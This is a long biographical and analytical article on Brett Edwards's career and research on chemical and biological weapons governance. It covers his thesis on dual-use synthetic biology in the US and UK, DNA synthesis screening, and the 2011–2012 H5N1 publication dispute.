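# Brett Edwards: his career and work on chemical and biological weapons and emerging technology

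## Education, posts and projects at the University of Bath

Brett Edwards is a senior lecturer at the University of Bath, where he works in the Department of Politics, Languages and International Studies. His research is about how governments, scientists and international bodies try to stop people from turning biology and chemistry into weapons. Most of his main writing concerns synthetic biology and the security fears around it, the 2011–2012 dispute over bird flu research, and the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war.

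This work centres on dual use, the possibility that the same research or technology can serve both beneficial and hostile purposes. For example, a technique for building a virus from its genetic sequence might help both a vaccine laboratory and someone planning an attack. Synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to the design and building of biological parts and organisms, raises the problem especially clearly because its whole aim is to make biology easier to engineer.

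Two treaties set the legal background. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological and toxin weapons. It binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Both treaties go further than the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of such weapons but not their development or production, as Maskell (2026) explains in *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban*.

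### Education and posts

Edwards studied biology and politics as an undergraduate at Aston University (2008) and has a master's degree in biotechnological law and ethics from the University of Sheffield (2009), according to his author profile at The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers.

Edwards has worked at Bath since October 2010, and was a teaching fellow, research assistant and research associate there before he became a lecturer. The start date comes from *Engaging and informing a wider audience in contemporary Conflict and Security research*, a case study that the university submitted to the UK's 2021 national research assessment. Most of the available figures on his teaching and outreach come from the same case study. They call for some caution, because universities write these case studies to show that their research has had effects outside academia,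 and public funding depends partly on the result.

During those years he also wrote his PhD thesis, *The Ethics and Governance of Dual-Use Synthetic Biology* (2014), with money from the Wellcome Trust, a London charity that funds health research. Alexander Kelle and Adrian Hyde-Price supervised it, and Bath awarded the degree on 17 September 2014. Kelle had already written on the control of chemical and biological weapons with Malcolm Dando, a Bradford scholar who became one of Edwards's regular collaborators. The thesis compares how the United States and the United Kingdom dealt with the dual-use side of synthetic biology between 2003 and 2012, using official documents and interviews with senior figures. Edwards presented it as the first substantive comparison of the two countries' approaches. His short 2019 book, *Insecurity and Emerging Biotechnology*, covers the broader question of how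 new fields of science come to count as security concerns.

The University of Bath describes Edwards's approach as qualitative and constructivist. Constructivists in international relations hold that people shape threats and interests through argument, habit and institutions, rather than states simply discovering them. Edwards is particularly interested in how this happens when officials or scientists define a problem as "technical", since the definition affects whose expertise counts and which questions are overlooked.

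In 2013, before he had finished the doctorate, he spent time at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs members of the UK Parliament on science. *Science in Parliament* (2013) listed him in its autumn issue among the office's fellows, again with Wellcome Trust support. A later fellow describes the work in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Bioethics and Parliament*. That fellow spent three months at the office in 2016 producing one four-page briefing on a topic its board had chosen.

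The dates of his promotions are less clear. He was still a research associate in October 2014, a month after Bath awarded the PhD. He later became a lecturer, and was a senior lecturer by early 2021, when the university was completing its assessment submission. The International Risk Podcast, which has had him as a guest, gives the fuller title of Senior Lecturer in Security and Public Policy. Some web pages, including the one for his online course, still list him as a lecturer. He was still in the same department in July 2026.

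### Biochemical Security 2030

The research associate's post was on a project called Biochemical Security 2030, led by David Galbreath, a Bath professor who works on security and military technology. The Economic and Social Research Council, the UK's public funder of social science, funded the project. Its data record, *Biochemical security 2030* (Galbreath, 2017), also lists the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the defence ministry, as a funder. The university's project register dates the project from March 2013 to January 2015, but the assessment submission gives its length as 18 months.

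The project dealt with a practical weakness in both treaties, which is that science has advanced since diplomats negotiated them. Galbreath's team worried that advances in the life sciences could put chemical and biological weapons within reach of small groups as well as states, and that some might be new kinds of weapon against which the targets had no ready defence. The team concentrated on synthetic biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology, including new ways of delivering drugs into the body. Its members attended the BWC's meetings of experts and of member states in 2013 and 2014, along with the equivalent CWC meetings, and collected and reported on the documents governments presented there. They then wrote recommendations for the diplomats.

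These recommendations appeared in a series of short policy papers. The four-page opening primer, *Science and Technology Review in the BWC and CWC* (2013), argued that scientific developments bear on many articles of the two conventions, so member states need to review those developments regularly. Edwards edited and coordinated all ten peer-reviewed briefs, and the project emailed them to more than 300 recipients, including CWC member states and the national authorities responsible for implementing the treaty.

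One paper in the series, *Down the Slippery Slope*, covers incapacitating chemical agents, which are drugs meant to knock people out rather than kill them. They can still kill, as they did in October 2002, when an agent used to help free hostages in a Moscow theatre killed a number of them. The project published the paper jointly with researchers at the University of Bradford on the twelfth anniversary of the siege. According to the University of Bath's press release, *Report shines spotlight on incapacitating chemical agent weapons* (2014), the CWC absolutely prohibits the use of such agents in armed conflict, but states disagree about whether, and when, police may use them. *Down the Slippery Slope* documented research by Russian scientists that could apply to such weapons, the Chinese military's possession of them and their earlier use by Israeli security services. It also looked at relevant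 research in several other countries, including the UK and the United States, although both governments had declared in 2013 that they neither developed nor possessed such weapons.

Michael Crowley of Bradford then took the findings to the OPCW. In his *Statement to the 19th Conference of States Parties*, given on behalf of both the Bradford and Bath projects, he told the CWC's member states that no OPCW policy-making body had ever given clear guidance on the police question, which left each government to interpret its own obligations. He asked them to create a mechanism within the OPCW to settle it, and in the meantime to halt any development of incapacitating weapons for law enforcement. He argued that there was still time to act because few states seemed to hold such weapons, but that if the organisation waited, states might begin to suspect one another and start their own programmes.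 Edwards's part in this was mostly editorial. In the press release he described the paper as covering one of several issues that needed continued attention from governments and a growing range of other groups.

Galbreath and Edwards also organised three events for the project, in London, Geneva and Bath, which more than 100 experts and diplomats attended. The London event was a conference at the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, in November 2014. *Biological and Chemical Security Symposium*, CBRNE Central's listing for specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, shows a programme on recent science, national approaches to governing dual-use research, and how quickly the two treaties respond to change. The speakers included Jonathan Forman of the OPCW, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson of the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and Dando.

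It is difficult to judge how much influence this work had, because there is fairly good evidence that it reached the right people but only thin evidence that it changed policy. The university's submission quotes a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, who wrote that the findings had fed into BWC meetings, a defence ministry review and discussions across UK government departments. A chemistry professor praised the project's website, which had drawn about 22,000 hits, as a standard resource for journalists and academics. But both wrote their statements for the submission in November 2020, more than five years after the project ended, and neither of the quoted passages names a decision that changed because of a brief.

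### Teaching outside the university

Edwards has put a good deal of effort into teaching people who are not Bath students. His largest project of this kind is *Next Generation Biosecurity*, the university's free-to-join online course. He teaches it with Kathryn Millett, the director of Biosecure, a company that works on biosecurity education, training and policy. The course grew out of a partnership between the university and the UK Foreign Office, with Edwards as the academic liaison. It takes six weeks at about four hours a week. It covers how laboratory workers can prevent accidents and misuse, then the rules and institutions outside the laboratory, and ends with exercises in spotting security problems in one's own research. The intended audience includes biosafety officers, early-career life scientists, and people in public health and international relations.

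By January 2021, according to the University of Bath, the course had run seven times with more than 2,700 users, and 97% of those who answered the closing survey reported new knowledge or skills. The university does not give the number who answered, and people who finish a voluntary course are likely to be more satisfied with it than those who drop out. Enrolment had reached 5,516 by early 2025, roughly double the figure four years earlier. The submission's headline figure of over 12,000 participants covers two courses, and most of those people took the other one, on remote warfare, which Edwards's colleague Wali Aslam designed. The University of Bath's *Improving the response to technological, biological, and chemical threats*, a summary of the group's research, gives the course's launch date as 2020, which would have left barely enough time for seven six-week runs by the following January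 unless some of them overlapped.

The courses in Ukraine were much smaller and more specialised. Edwards designed and taught them for the Science and Technology Centre in Ukraine, in November 2019 and, online, in December 2020. They covered export control for dual-use goods, the rules by which a state decides which materials, equipment and know-how with both civilian and weapons uses may leave the country, and who may receive them. Just over 25 practitioners and teachers had attended by the time of the submission. The European Commission funded the programme as part of its efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The project leader who commissioned Edwards wrote that nobody had previously taught this material in Eastern Europe, and called the course "a significant institutional and cultural change". That is a strong claim to make about two courses, though many of the participants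 were teachers who could pass the material on.

Edwards has reached far more people through his articles for The Conversation on chemical weapons in Syria and the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England. The university says these articles have been read more than 50,000 times, but the readership data it cites end in July 2017, so the count must exclude anything he wrote about the Salisbury poisoning.

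### History and civil protection

Much of Edwards's public work since 2021 has been historical. In September 2021 he started *Poisons and Pestilence*, a podcast on the history of biological and chemical warfare, which has reached 47 episodes and about 34,600 downloads. It began with prehistoric poison arrows and moved forward in roughly chronological order. The fourth episode covers the first five centuries AD, and a later one covers roughly the eight centuries up to the Black Death. Special episodes interrupt the sequence, and two early ones deal with Cold War trials in which British government scientists studied how a biological attack might spread. The scientists spread zinc cadmium sulphide over large parts of the UK and released bacteria, including *E. coli*, in the open air over populated areas. The second special also follows the political fallout in the 1990s, when the trials came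 to wider public attention. The tone is informal, and Edwards is fond of puns, but he publishes show notes and points listeners to the scholarly histories and official inquiries.

He covered some of the same ground for students in "Biological Weapons from the Ancient World to 1945", a 13-page chapter in the 2024 textbook *Essentials of Biological Security*. Dando and Lijun Shang of London Metropolitan University were among the book's editors. Shang and Edwards had already worked together on The Trench's *The Retort*, a series of educational videos for the public ahead of the 2022 and 2023 review conferences of the two treaties, for which Edwards presented a history of chemical and biological weapons. Both men also contributed, with Novossiolova and others, to *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2022), an academic article on strengthening the treaties.

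According to his profile at RUSI, a London defence think tank, Edwards also leads the CBR Cohort, an annual meeting of UK specialists in preventing and responding to chemical, biological and radiological threats. The 2026 meeting, held at Bath on 9–10 July, had a much broader scope. *Echoes of the Past* (Edwards, 2026) describes a programme for police, emergency planners, academics and voluntary organisations on what present-day planners could learn from the history of British civil defence. The Bath Policing Academic Centre of Excellence funded it, and the National Voluntary Civil Aid Services sponsored it. Attendees took part in Exercise GRAPPLE, a tabletop simulation in which police, government bodies, volunteers and the public have to cope with a national emergency as international tension rises.

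The meeting drew on police home defence manuals from the 1960s to the 1980s, which Cohort members hold in their archives. The manuals covered displaced people, protecting transport routes and public order during severe disruption. Edwards argued that police would face much the same tasks today, and that the current mix of digital, physical and political threats is therefore less new than many planners assume.

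## How synthetic biology came to be treated as a security problem

By the mid-2000s, officials and scientists in the US and Europe were paying far more attention to the security side of synthetic biology than to that of similar new fields, such as nanobiotechnology. In his PhD thesis, *The Ethics and Governance of Dual-Use Synthetic Biology*, Edwards tries to explain why, and what the US and UK governments did about it. His formal question is how far the ideas, practices and politics of security account for the way the two countries governed the dual-use side of new science. He chose them because they had reacted so differently to the threat of bioterrorism after 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people in the US.

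Besides documents and recorded interviews, Edwards drew on dozens of informal conversations, many on the fringes of conferences. The people he spoke to included senior officials at US health agencies, drafters of reports for the UK's scientific academies, diplomats and leading synthetic biologists. Some of the scientists were reluctant to talk. One, who had recently co-written a paper on dual use, said the issue had "all been dealt with" in 2006 and ended the interview. Edwards withheld many of the names so that people would speak frankly, so readers often cannot tell whose view they are getting. He tried to make up for this by checking what he heard against public documents.

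### Securitization

The thesis takes its main theory from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In their account, securitization begins when someone with authority declares that something people value, such as the state, faces a threat to its survival. If the right audience accepts the claim, the issue leaves ordinary politics, and leaders can take measures they could not otherwise justify. The theory is much more about how people come to agree that something is a threat than about how dangerous it is.

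Edwards thought this version put too much weight on single dramatic moments. Most decisions about dual-use biology come out of committees, consultations and draft guidelines, so he studied securitization as a longer policy process. He borrowed from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that a policy is adopted when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide.

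He also split securitization into two kinds. Primary securitization sets the rules for making future policy on an issue, including who is in charge and who can take part. Secondary securitization is what people do under those rules to propose, promote, carry out or resist particular measures. Setting up a government board to deal with risky research is primary securitization, and drafting the board's review procedures is secondary. The distinction is useful because a group can win the right to handle a problem and then do very little about it.

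### The four domains

Edwards argues that each country dealt with dual-use biology through four largely separate areas of government and expertise rather than a single policy. Each of these areas, which he calls domains, had its own laws, institutions and habits of reasoning.

| Domain | Usual business | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosafety | Preventing laboratory accidents and escapes | Federal guidelines bind institutions that take money from the National Institutes of Health; local committees review experiments | Health and safety law covers laboratories, and a national regulator enforces it |
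| Anti-terrorism | Keeping weapons materials away from attackers | Laws of 2001 and 2002 restrict who may hold listed pathogens, with criminal penalties | Tighter controls on listed pathogens, but little change in how scientists work |
| Public health | Detecting and responding to disease | Heavy spending on biodefence research, and open disputes about its risks | Planning for outbreaks of any origin, with little biodefence research |
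| New and emerging science and technology | Debating the social and ethical effects of new fields | Social scientists work inside a federally funded synthetic biology centre | Research councils fund ethical and social work within seven research networks |

A concern changes as it moves between domains because the people in each ask what their existing tools can do about it. In debates about emerging technology, where participants can speculate freely but have little power to regulate, the worry about synthetic biology was broad, covering terrorists, hobbyists, criminals and governments, and the possibility that building organisms would one day take much less skill. Biosafety specialists narrowed it to whether a particular experiment in a particular laboratory was acceptable, because a local committee can decide that. Anti-terrorism officials focused on who could get hold of a listed pathogen.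 Edwards says that concerns that fit none of the existing systems are "externalised", meaning that people may keep mentioning them but no institution takes them up.

Edwards had expected anti-terrorism and public health to dominate, at least in the US, but both turned out to matter less. The debates about emerging technology produced most of the concerns, and biosafety largely determined which of them got a response. Edwards drew the boundaries between these domains himself, and some bodies straddle them. The National Institutes of Health, for instance, funds research, writes biosafety guidelines and provides staff support for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research. The scheme is therefore more useful for tracing how an argument moved through government than for separating institutions.

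### Who screens the DNA?

The most detailed example in the thesis is gene synthesis, the making of DNA to order. In 2002 researchers showed that they could build poliovirus from DNA they had bought by mail. This suggested that terrorists might get around the controls on dangerous pathogens by ordering a virus's genetic material in pieces and assembling it.

In 2004 George Church, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, proposed fairly strict controls under which companies would check DNA orders against the sequences of listed pathogens and the authorities would track the use of the chemicals and short DNA strands needed for synthesis. Edwards thinks this was the US government's best chance to impose tough controls, given the fear of bioterrorism and the backing of a prominent scientist. The government did not impose them. In 2006 the NSABB recommended that the government develop common screening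 standards and require researchers with federal money to buy only from companies that screened, but the White House was reluctant to regulate.

Britain had its own scare that year, when a *Guardian* journalist ordered a slightly altered fragment of smallpox DNA from a UK company, which sent it to a private address in London. The government's main public response was a meeting between departments. Officials concentrated on short DNA strands and on what small terrorist groups could do at the time, and paid little attention to the newer companies that were starting to make whole genes. They decided that existing rules were adequate and asked "key organisations" to warn them of any major technical change. The Ministry of Defence had also agreed in 2006 to investigate the field, but never did.

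Companies acted first. A US-led consortium published a screening proposal in 2007, but failed to find money and soon folded. Meanwhile, a handful of German companies had founded the Industry Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). They wanted to avoid the kind of public hostility that genetically modified crops had met in Europe, and they were unsure how governments would regulate their business. At a workshop in Munich in April 2008, they drew up a plan that included common screening practices and a shared database of the genes that make pathogens harmful. Five or six people ran the association in their spare time, on no more than about €10,000 a year.

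Even so, it was influential. The journal *Nature* praised the plan, and Germany submitted the association's code of conduct to a BWC meeting in 2008. The IASB wanted a human expert to take part in screening, which some companies disliked because it would add delay and expense. Two large firms, Geneart and DNA2.0, proposed a rival standard in 2009, but it failed within weeks. They then joined other big suppliers in a second proposal whose technical requirements closely resembled the IASB's. Edwards's explanation is that the association's work had become the benchmark for any later proposal, partly because of the human check and partly because it had consulted people outside the industry. By 2009 companies with an estimated 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity had signed up to one of the two industry standards.

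In Edwards's terms, the US-led consortium succeeded at primary securitization, because it established that industry could make policy in this area, but failed at secondary securitization, because nobody carried out its proposal. He also counts the British meeting as successful primary securitization, because it created a process for dealing with gene synthesis in the name of security, though one could equally describe it as a decision to take no action for the time being. His use of the term is much broader than that of Buzan and his colleagues, who had emergency measures in mind.

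There is also little evidence that the IASB changed what companies did in Britain. Edwards found no public figures on how many UK suppliers screened their orders, and UK scientists repeatedly told him that they bought whatever was cheap and reliable, regardless of the seller's policy. Work on the database was slow, and he found hardly any public sign of further work on common practices after 2009. The association did clearly set the standard that others expected of suppliers, and European officials at times pointed to its work as a reason not to act themselves.

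The US government issued its own screening guidance in 2010. It was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA, and critics thought it weaker than the industry's rules. Edwards thinks the guidance was lenient partly because the health department led the drafting, and public health officials did not want new rules to hold up medical and defensive research.

Governments have since become more involved, though mostly without passing new laws. The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. A US framework that year made federal research money conditional on buying from companies that screen, much as the NSABB had suggested in 2006. An executive order in May 2025 then required officials to revise or replace the framework.

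### What the comparison found

People in both countries talked about much the same dangers. Edwards lists terrorists synthesising a listed pathogen, an escape through careless laboratory work, criminals making drugs such as LSD, a student prank that goes wrong, and scientists contributing to a secret state weapons programme. But a scenario could come up in reports and interviews without anyone making policy on it.

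The UK took most of its misuse scenarios from the United States. European and British reports on synthetic biology discussed these scenarios when the UK had hardly any synthetic biologists. The reports called for proper assessment of the risks, but little followed. In a 2012 article, "A life scientist, an engineer and a social scientist walk into a lab", Edwards and his supervisor Kelle examined seven research networks funded by the UK's research councils, in which social scientists were supposed to work alongside biologists and engineers. They found that the networks paid minimal attention to dual use and did very little to promote teaching about it, even though British institutions said they favoured education as the response.

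More happened in the US, in part because scientists and companies thought that Washington might regulate them if they did nothing. Edwards concludes that the usual choice between "top-down" state control and "bottom-up" self-governance is misleading, because voluntary schemes depended on a state that could fund them, approve them or threaten regulation. His account of how people in the industry argued is persuasive, but it is harder to show that fear of regulation caused the screening standards. Edwards leaves open whether the US government could have brought in regulation in 2006 if industry and academics had not acted first.

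The US also had the NSABB, which gave the issue a permanent forum that Britain lacked. The government adopted the board's recommendations selectively and often years late, which limited its influence. The board proposed a system for reviewing dual-use research in 2007, but the government didn't introduce federal review until 2012, after the dispute over bird flu experiments.

Neither country had a public process for considering how synthetic biology might contribute to state weapons programmes. This surprised Edwards, since military agencies in both were investing in the field. He worried that growing military interest could eventually lead states to doubt one another's commitment to the BWC, though he did not accuse the agencies of weapons work and thought most of the projects he knew of were unobjectionable. He expected both countries to keep making policy in response to press scares, scandals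 and disasters.

### "Speculative ethics"

Edwards developed the point about state programmes in *Taking stock of security concerns related to synthetic biology* (2014), an opinion article in *Frontiers in Public Health*. A report by the German Ethics Council prompted the article. The council wanted a law requiring researchers to consult a national committee before starting certain kinds of dual-use work. Most other countries relied on a patchwork of largely voluntary measures.

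In the article he describes how broad anxieties led to narrow actions. Early discussions of synthetic biology covered both bioterrorism and biological warfare, but governments had little interest in new laws beyond small changes to laboratory safety and security rules. The major American reports then started from local review of research and set aside whatever a local committee could not manage. The most influential was *Synthetic Genomics: Options for Governance* (2007), funded by the Sloan Foundation, a US charity. A committee that reviews individual experiments cannot judge whether an entire field is making biological weapons more attractive to governments, so that possibility largely disappeared from the American debate. In Europe it received substantial attention only later, for example in a 2012 report by a United Nations crime research institute.

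Claire Marris and Nikolas Rose, two social scientists who worked closely with British synthetic biologists, thought people were already worrying too much about misuse. In a 2012 *New Scientist* article, "Let's get real on synthetic biology", they complained that commentators overestimated how easily anyone could make a pathogen. They called this "speculative ethics" and said it distracted from more pressing questions, such as what synthetic biologists were doing, how difficult they were finding it, and whether the results would serve the public good.

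Edwards accepts part of this. In *Taking stock of security concerns related to synthetic biology* he says that many of the broader concerns are better described as anxieties than as risks, and that he is not claiming an imminent threat. He points out that nobody had funded a systematic, nationwide study of how different institutions handle dual-use problems. Without one, he says, borrowing the phrase, much of the discussion would remain "speculative ethics". He therefore wants to collect the missing evidence, whereas Marris and Rose wanted to move the conversation on to other subjects. In the thesis he also warned that treating dual use as a matter of ethics rather than risk had practical consequences, because British institutions assessed and managed risks but mostly just discussed ethical issues.

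This reply is reasonable but limited. A survey of how universities review research would show whether their procedures work, but it would reveal little about how likely misuse is, which is what Marris and Rose doubted. Edwards's argument is stronger for state programmes. The practical difficulty of synthetic biology is a good reason to doubt that a small terrorist group could use it, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a government could, since a government can hire experts and pay for years of failed experiments.

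### From two countries to the international level

The thesis covered international bodies only where they affected US or UK policy. Edwards went further in *Insecurity and Emerging Biotechnology* (2019), which again uses synthetic biology as its main case. The book treats the field as an example of both the potential and the limits of trying to govern a technology before it causes harm.

The book's framework begins in its second chapter with what Edwards calls the "three paradoxes of innovation security". Three later chapters each examine a set of dilemmas. The first, *Synthetic Biology and the Dilemmas of Innovation*, is about the scientific community. People inside and outside a young field often have competing visions of what it is for, which makes it difficult for the community to agree on its values and present them to others. *Synthetic Biology and the Dilemmas of Innovation Governance*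 is about the people who try to manage the consequences. They face questions beyond existing expertise and risk management systems, which is close to the thesis's argument about concerns that no institution takes up.

The largest addition is the chapter *Synthetic Biology and Dilemmas of Insecurity*, which turns to the international level, including the United Nations system. At this level, governments and others present synthetic biology as both a threat and a benefit to global security. Some see security as a competition between states, while others see it as something states share, and arguments about synthetic biology tend to repeat that disagreement. The chapter lets Edwards address a problem he had found missing from national debates, which is that one country's defensive research can look threatening to another.

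He has also taken part in the kind of organised search for new issues that the thesis found lacking in Britain. In 2017 he and 28 others published "A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering" in the journal *eLife*. The paper, led by Bonnie Wintle, is a horizon scan, a structured attempt to spot developments before they become widely known. The group began with 70 candidate issues and narrowed them down over several rounds, favouring those that were new, could have a global impact and were little known outside the field. The final 20 included opportunities as well as risks, in areas such as health, energy and farming. The list depends heavily on who took part, and because it is collective, it does not show which issues Edwards himself considered most important.

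## The bird flu dispute and the case against "ethical dilemmas"

In late 2011 virologists, journal editors and governments began arguing over whether to publish two experiments that had produced bird flu viruses able to spread through the air between mammals. In *From Cases to Capacity?*, published online in 2013, Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout (2014) used the dispute to criticise the habit of describing dual use as a series of ethical dilemmas. They accept that dilemmas are useful for teaching scientists about misuse, but consider them a poor guide to how societies should govern research.

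They worried that this habit was undermining the "web of prevention". Husbands (2014) writes in *Responsibilities or Requirements* that the International Committee of the Red Cross introduced this idea in 2002 to stress that many communities would have to work together against biological weapons. Edwards and colleagues describe a web that includes teaching scientists about misuse, improving laboratory safety and security around the world, controlling exports, keeping state biodefence programmes open and proportionate, finding ways to trace attackers, and regularly reviewing new science. Most of this is politically difficult, so officials in the US and Europe have concentrated on what scientists and existing review committees can do.

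### The co-authors

James Revill was then at the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons at the University of Sussex. Much of his work is about making the BWC more effective despite its lack of a verification system. The University of Sussex's list of his publications, *James Revill*, includes a 2013 book for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research on how member states might review one another's compliance. He published a book on improvised explosive devices in 2016 and co-wrote several more reports for the UN institute between 2020 and 2022.

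Revill and Edwards have often worked together. They wrote a 2015 book chapter on what counts as the hostile use of chemicals, and a 2016 report for Bath on a decade of synthetic biology under the BWC and CWC. They and Masamichi Minehata, who had written on biosecurity education, also published a Spanish-language journal article in 2016 on a "web of prevention 2.0" for biological weapons.

Louise Bezuidenhout began as a laboratory scientist. She earned a PhD in cardiothoracic surgery at the University of Cape Town and did postdoctoral research in Edinburgh before turning to bioethics, according to the contributor notes in Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). When she wrote the article with Edwards, she was in the sociology and philosophy department at Exeter. She completed a second PhD there in 2013, on how scientists in developing countries deal with ethical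 questions such as dual use, and then became a research fellow at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa.

### Miller and Selgelid's position

The phrase "dual use dilemma" became more widely used after it appeared in an influential 2004 report by the US National Research Council. Miller and Selgelid, two philosophers working in Australia, defined it more fully in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007). They described a researcher who wants to do good, for instance by improving health, but whose results other people might use to kill. They called this an ethical dilemma for the researcher, and also for governments and anyone else with the power to help or stop the work.

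They began by presuming that research is permissible, then listed eleven kinds of experiment that need special scrutiny. They also compared five systems of control, from leaving everything to individual scientists to giving government the final say. They rejected both extremes and a system of university committees with no compulsory training or laboratory licensing.

That left two systems Miller and Selgelid could support, and they saw no decisive reason to prefer either. In one, committees at research institutions decide which experiments go ahead, while the law requires licences, training and security checks on staff. In the other, an independent authority of scientists, security experts and ethicists makes the final decision on both experiments and publication.

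### Two objections

Edwards and colleagues object, first, that scientists seldom experience dual use as a dilemma, a point they take largely from Jim Whitman of the University of Bradford. Whitman's *When Dual Use Issues Are So Abundant, Why Are Dual Use Dilemmas So Rare?* (2010) argued that it is misleading to focus dual-use ethics on dilemmas and to make working scientists responsible for noticing them. As Edwards and colleagues report his view, scientists and institutions tend to weigh costs and benefits as they would in any other decision, rather than feel caught between a duty to do good and a duty to avoid harm. Many never notice that their work could be misused, and others explain the problem away or treat it as somebody else's job.

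The authors attribute this more to working conditions than to bad character. Economic priorities and institutional interests shape what scientists study and what they notice. Bezuidenhout had also pointed out that measures against misuse depend on basics such as laboratory facilities, waste disposal and border controls, which an individual researcher can do little about.

Their other objection is political. Since 2004 American advisers had promoted local review of research as a main response to dual use. If it worked, reviewers should have been finding more and more dilemmas. But the public knew of only a handful of experiments flagged as a possible concern, which gave outsiders a reason to doubt that scientists could police themselves. Local review also leaves out larger questions, as Edwards argued in his thesis too. A local committee cannot settle whether anyone should fund a certain kind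 of research at all, or whether a line of work will cause trouble in twenty years. Edwards and colleagues think those questions need review at a higher political level.

### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 is a bird flu that people had caught from birds. Evans (2015), in *Dual-use decision making*, puts the death rate in human cases at 59%, so a version that spread easily between people could be devastating. Two teams, both funded by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had produced modified viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin.

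The NSABB reviewed the two papers in November 2011. It recommended that the authors remove some details that might help someone misuse the work, and add material on its public health value and the existing security oversight. The National Institutes of Health eventually backed this advice.

Edwards and colleagues argue that if dual use were a matter of resolving dilemmas, the dispute should have ended when reviewers identified a problem, discussed it and reached a decision. But the editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts, said he would cut details only once the US government had a clear plan for giving them to scientists with a legitimate need. The World Health Organization feared that the affair could undermine international agreements on sharing flu samples and the benefits of research on them. The press grew more alarmed, and leading researchers challenged the board's technical reasoning.

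In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. The pause lasted a year, as the Oxford philosopher Douglas notes in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014). The researchers also asked the NSABB to reconsider. Meanwhile, the Dutch government asked Fouchier to apply for an export permit before presenting his research abroad.

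The World Health Organization held a technical meeting in Geneva on 16–17 February, and its report supported publishing the experiments in full. In late March, the NSABB reversed its advice after examining revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. The board reasoned that the revised papers did not appear to enable dangerous misuse immediately, and that, according to new evidence, knowing specific mutations might improve disease surveillance. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the board had relied on a one-sided account of the risks and benefits.

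Edwards and colleagues find no sign that the scientists felt torn. Fouchier had followed the safety and security rules that applied to him, and in April 2012 he told a meeting at the Royal Society that the research should have been done and published. He accepted that security specialists could help regulate research settings, but not that they should influence what scientists study. Edwards and colleagues attribute the pause mainly to politics because it came after the NSABB's advice and the row that followed, although it comes closer to the paralysis of a real dilemma.

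They use the reversal to support their political objection. A journal editor, a UN agency, a European government and the researchers themselves had all helped to reopen a decision by an American advisory board, so no single body could settle the matter. People also disagreed about much more than two papers. The virologist Peter Palese thought that the more dangerous a pathogen is, the more important it is to study it and share the results. A researcher at a US national laboratory was willing to accept tighter security even if it slowed such work down. Lynn Enquist, a member of the board, asked how work on these viruses should proceed and how many laboratories should be doing it, questions that a vote on whether to publish could not answer.

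### Weighing the argument

One case is not much evidence about how scientists think, and this one is biased. People know about the H5N1 papers because they turned into a political fight, so politics dominates the story. Hardly anyone hears about it when a researcher quietly drops a risky project. The authors' evidence about Fouchier's state of mind consists mostly of public remarks he made while defending his work, and they cite nothing comparable for Kawaoka. But H5N1 is so lethal that if scientists ever hesitate over risky work, one would expect them to hesitate over this, so the apparent lack of hesitation is some evidence for the authors' argument.

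A bigger problem with the claim that dilemmas are rare is that Edwards and colleagues treat a dilemma as a paralysing moment, while Miller and Selgelid's definition doesn't require anyone to feel paralysed. Their definition describes a conflict between possible good and possible harm. That conflict can exist whether or not the researcher notices it, so a finding that few scientists worry about misuse doesn't show that they are right not to worry. Miller and Selgelid thought that many life scientists were not well aware of dual use, which was partly why they wanted compulsory training. In the book version of their work, *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences* (2008), they say that scientists should sometimes avoid research with great potential for harmful misuse.

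Douglas examines what he calls scientific isolationism, the view that scientists can decide what to study without judging how others are likely to use the results. Most people expect arms manufacturers to consider how customers might use their products, and he sees no good reason to exempt scientists entirely. The best defence he finds is a division of labour in which regulators assess the uses of research and scientists do the research. That works only if regulators do their part, and Douglas thought that for many kinds of research they did not. Ethics committees, for example, mostly considered how researchers treated human subjects, and had no general instruction to consider what other people might do with the findings.

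Douglas also gives individual scientists more credit for the pause. Because it was voluntary, any of them could have broken it, so their choices to keep to it delayed the research by up to a year. This is compatible with Edwards's explanation, since a choice made under political pressure can still matter.

The claim about felt dilemmas therefore works better as a practical warning than as a refutation. A system that relies on scientists to notice problems will probably miss many of them. This is a good reason to build institutions that do not depend on scientists in this way, but scientists still have a duty to look for problems.

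The political objection is stronger, though slightly unfair to its targets. Miller and Selgelid did not leave everything to the researcher's conscience, since both systems they favoured had legal requirements and formal review. Selgelid (2009), in *Governance of dual-use research*, also examined US policy while calling the problem an ethical dilemma, so the term does not stop anyone from thinking about institutions. But reviewers in both systems would still have spent most of their time on individual proposals and papers, and Edwards is right that this leaves out the question of which lines of research a society should support.

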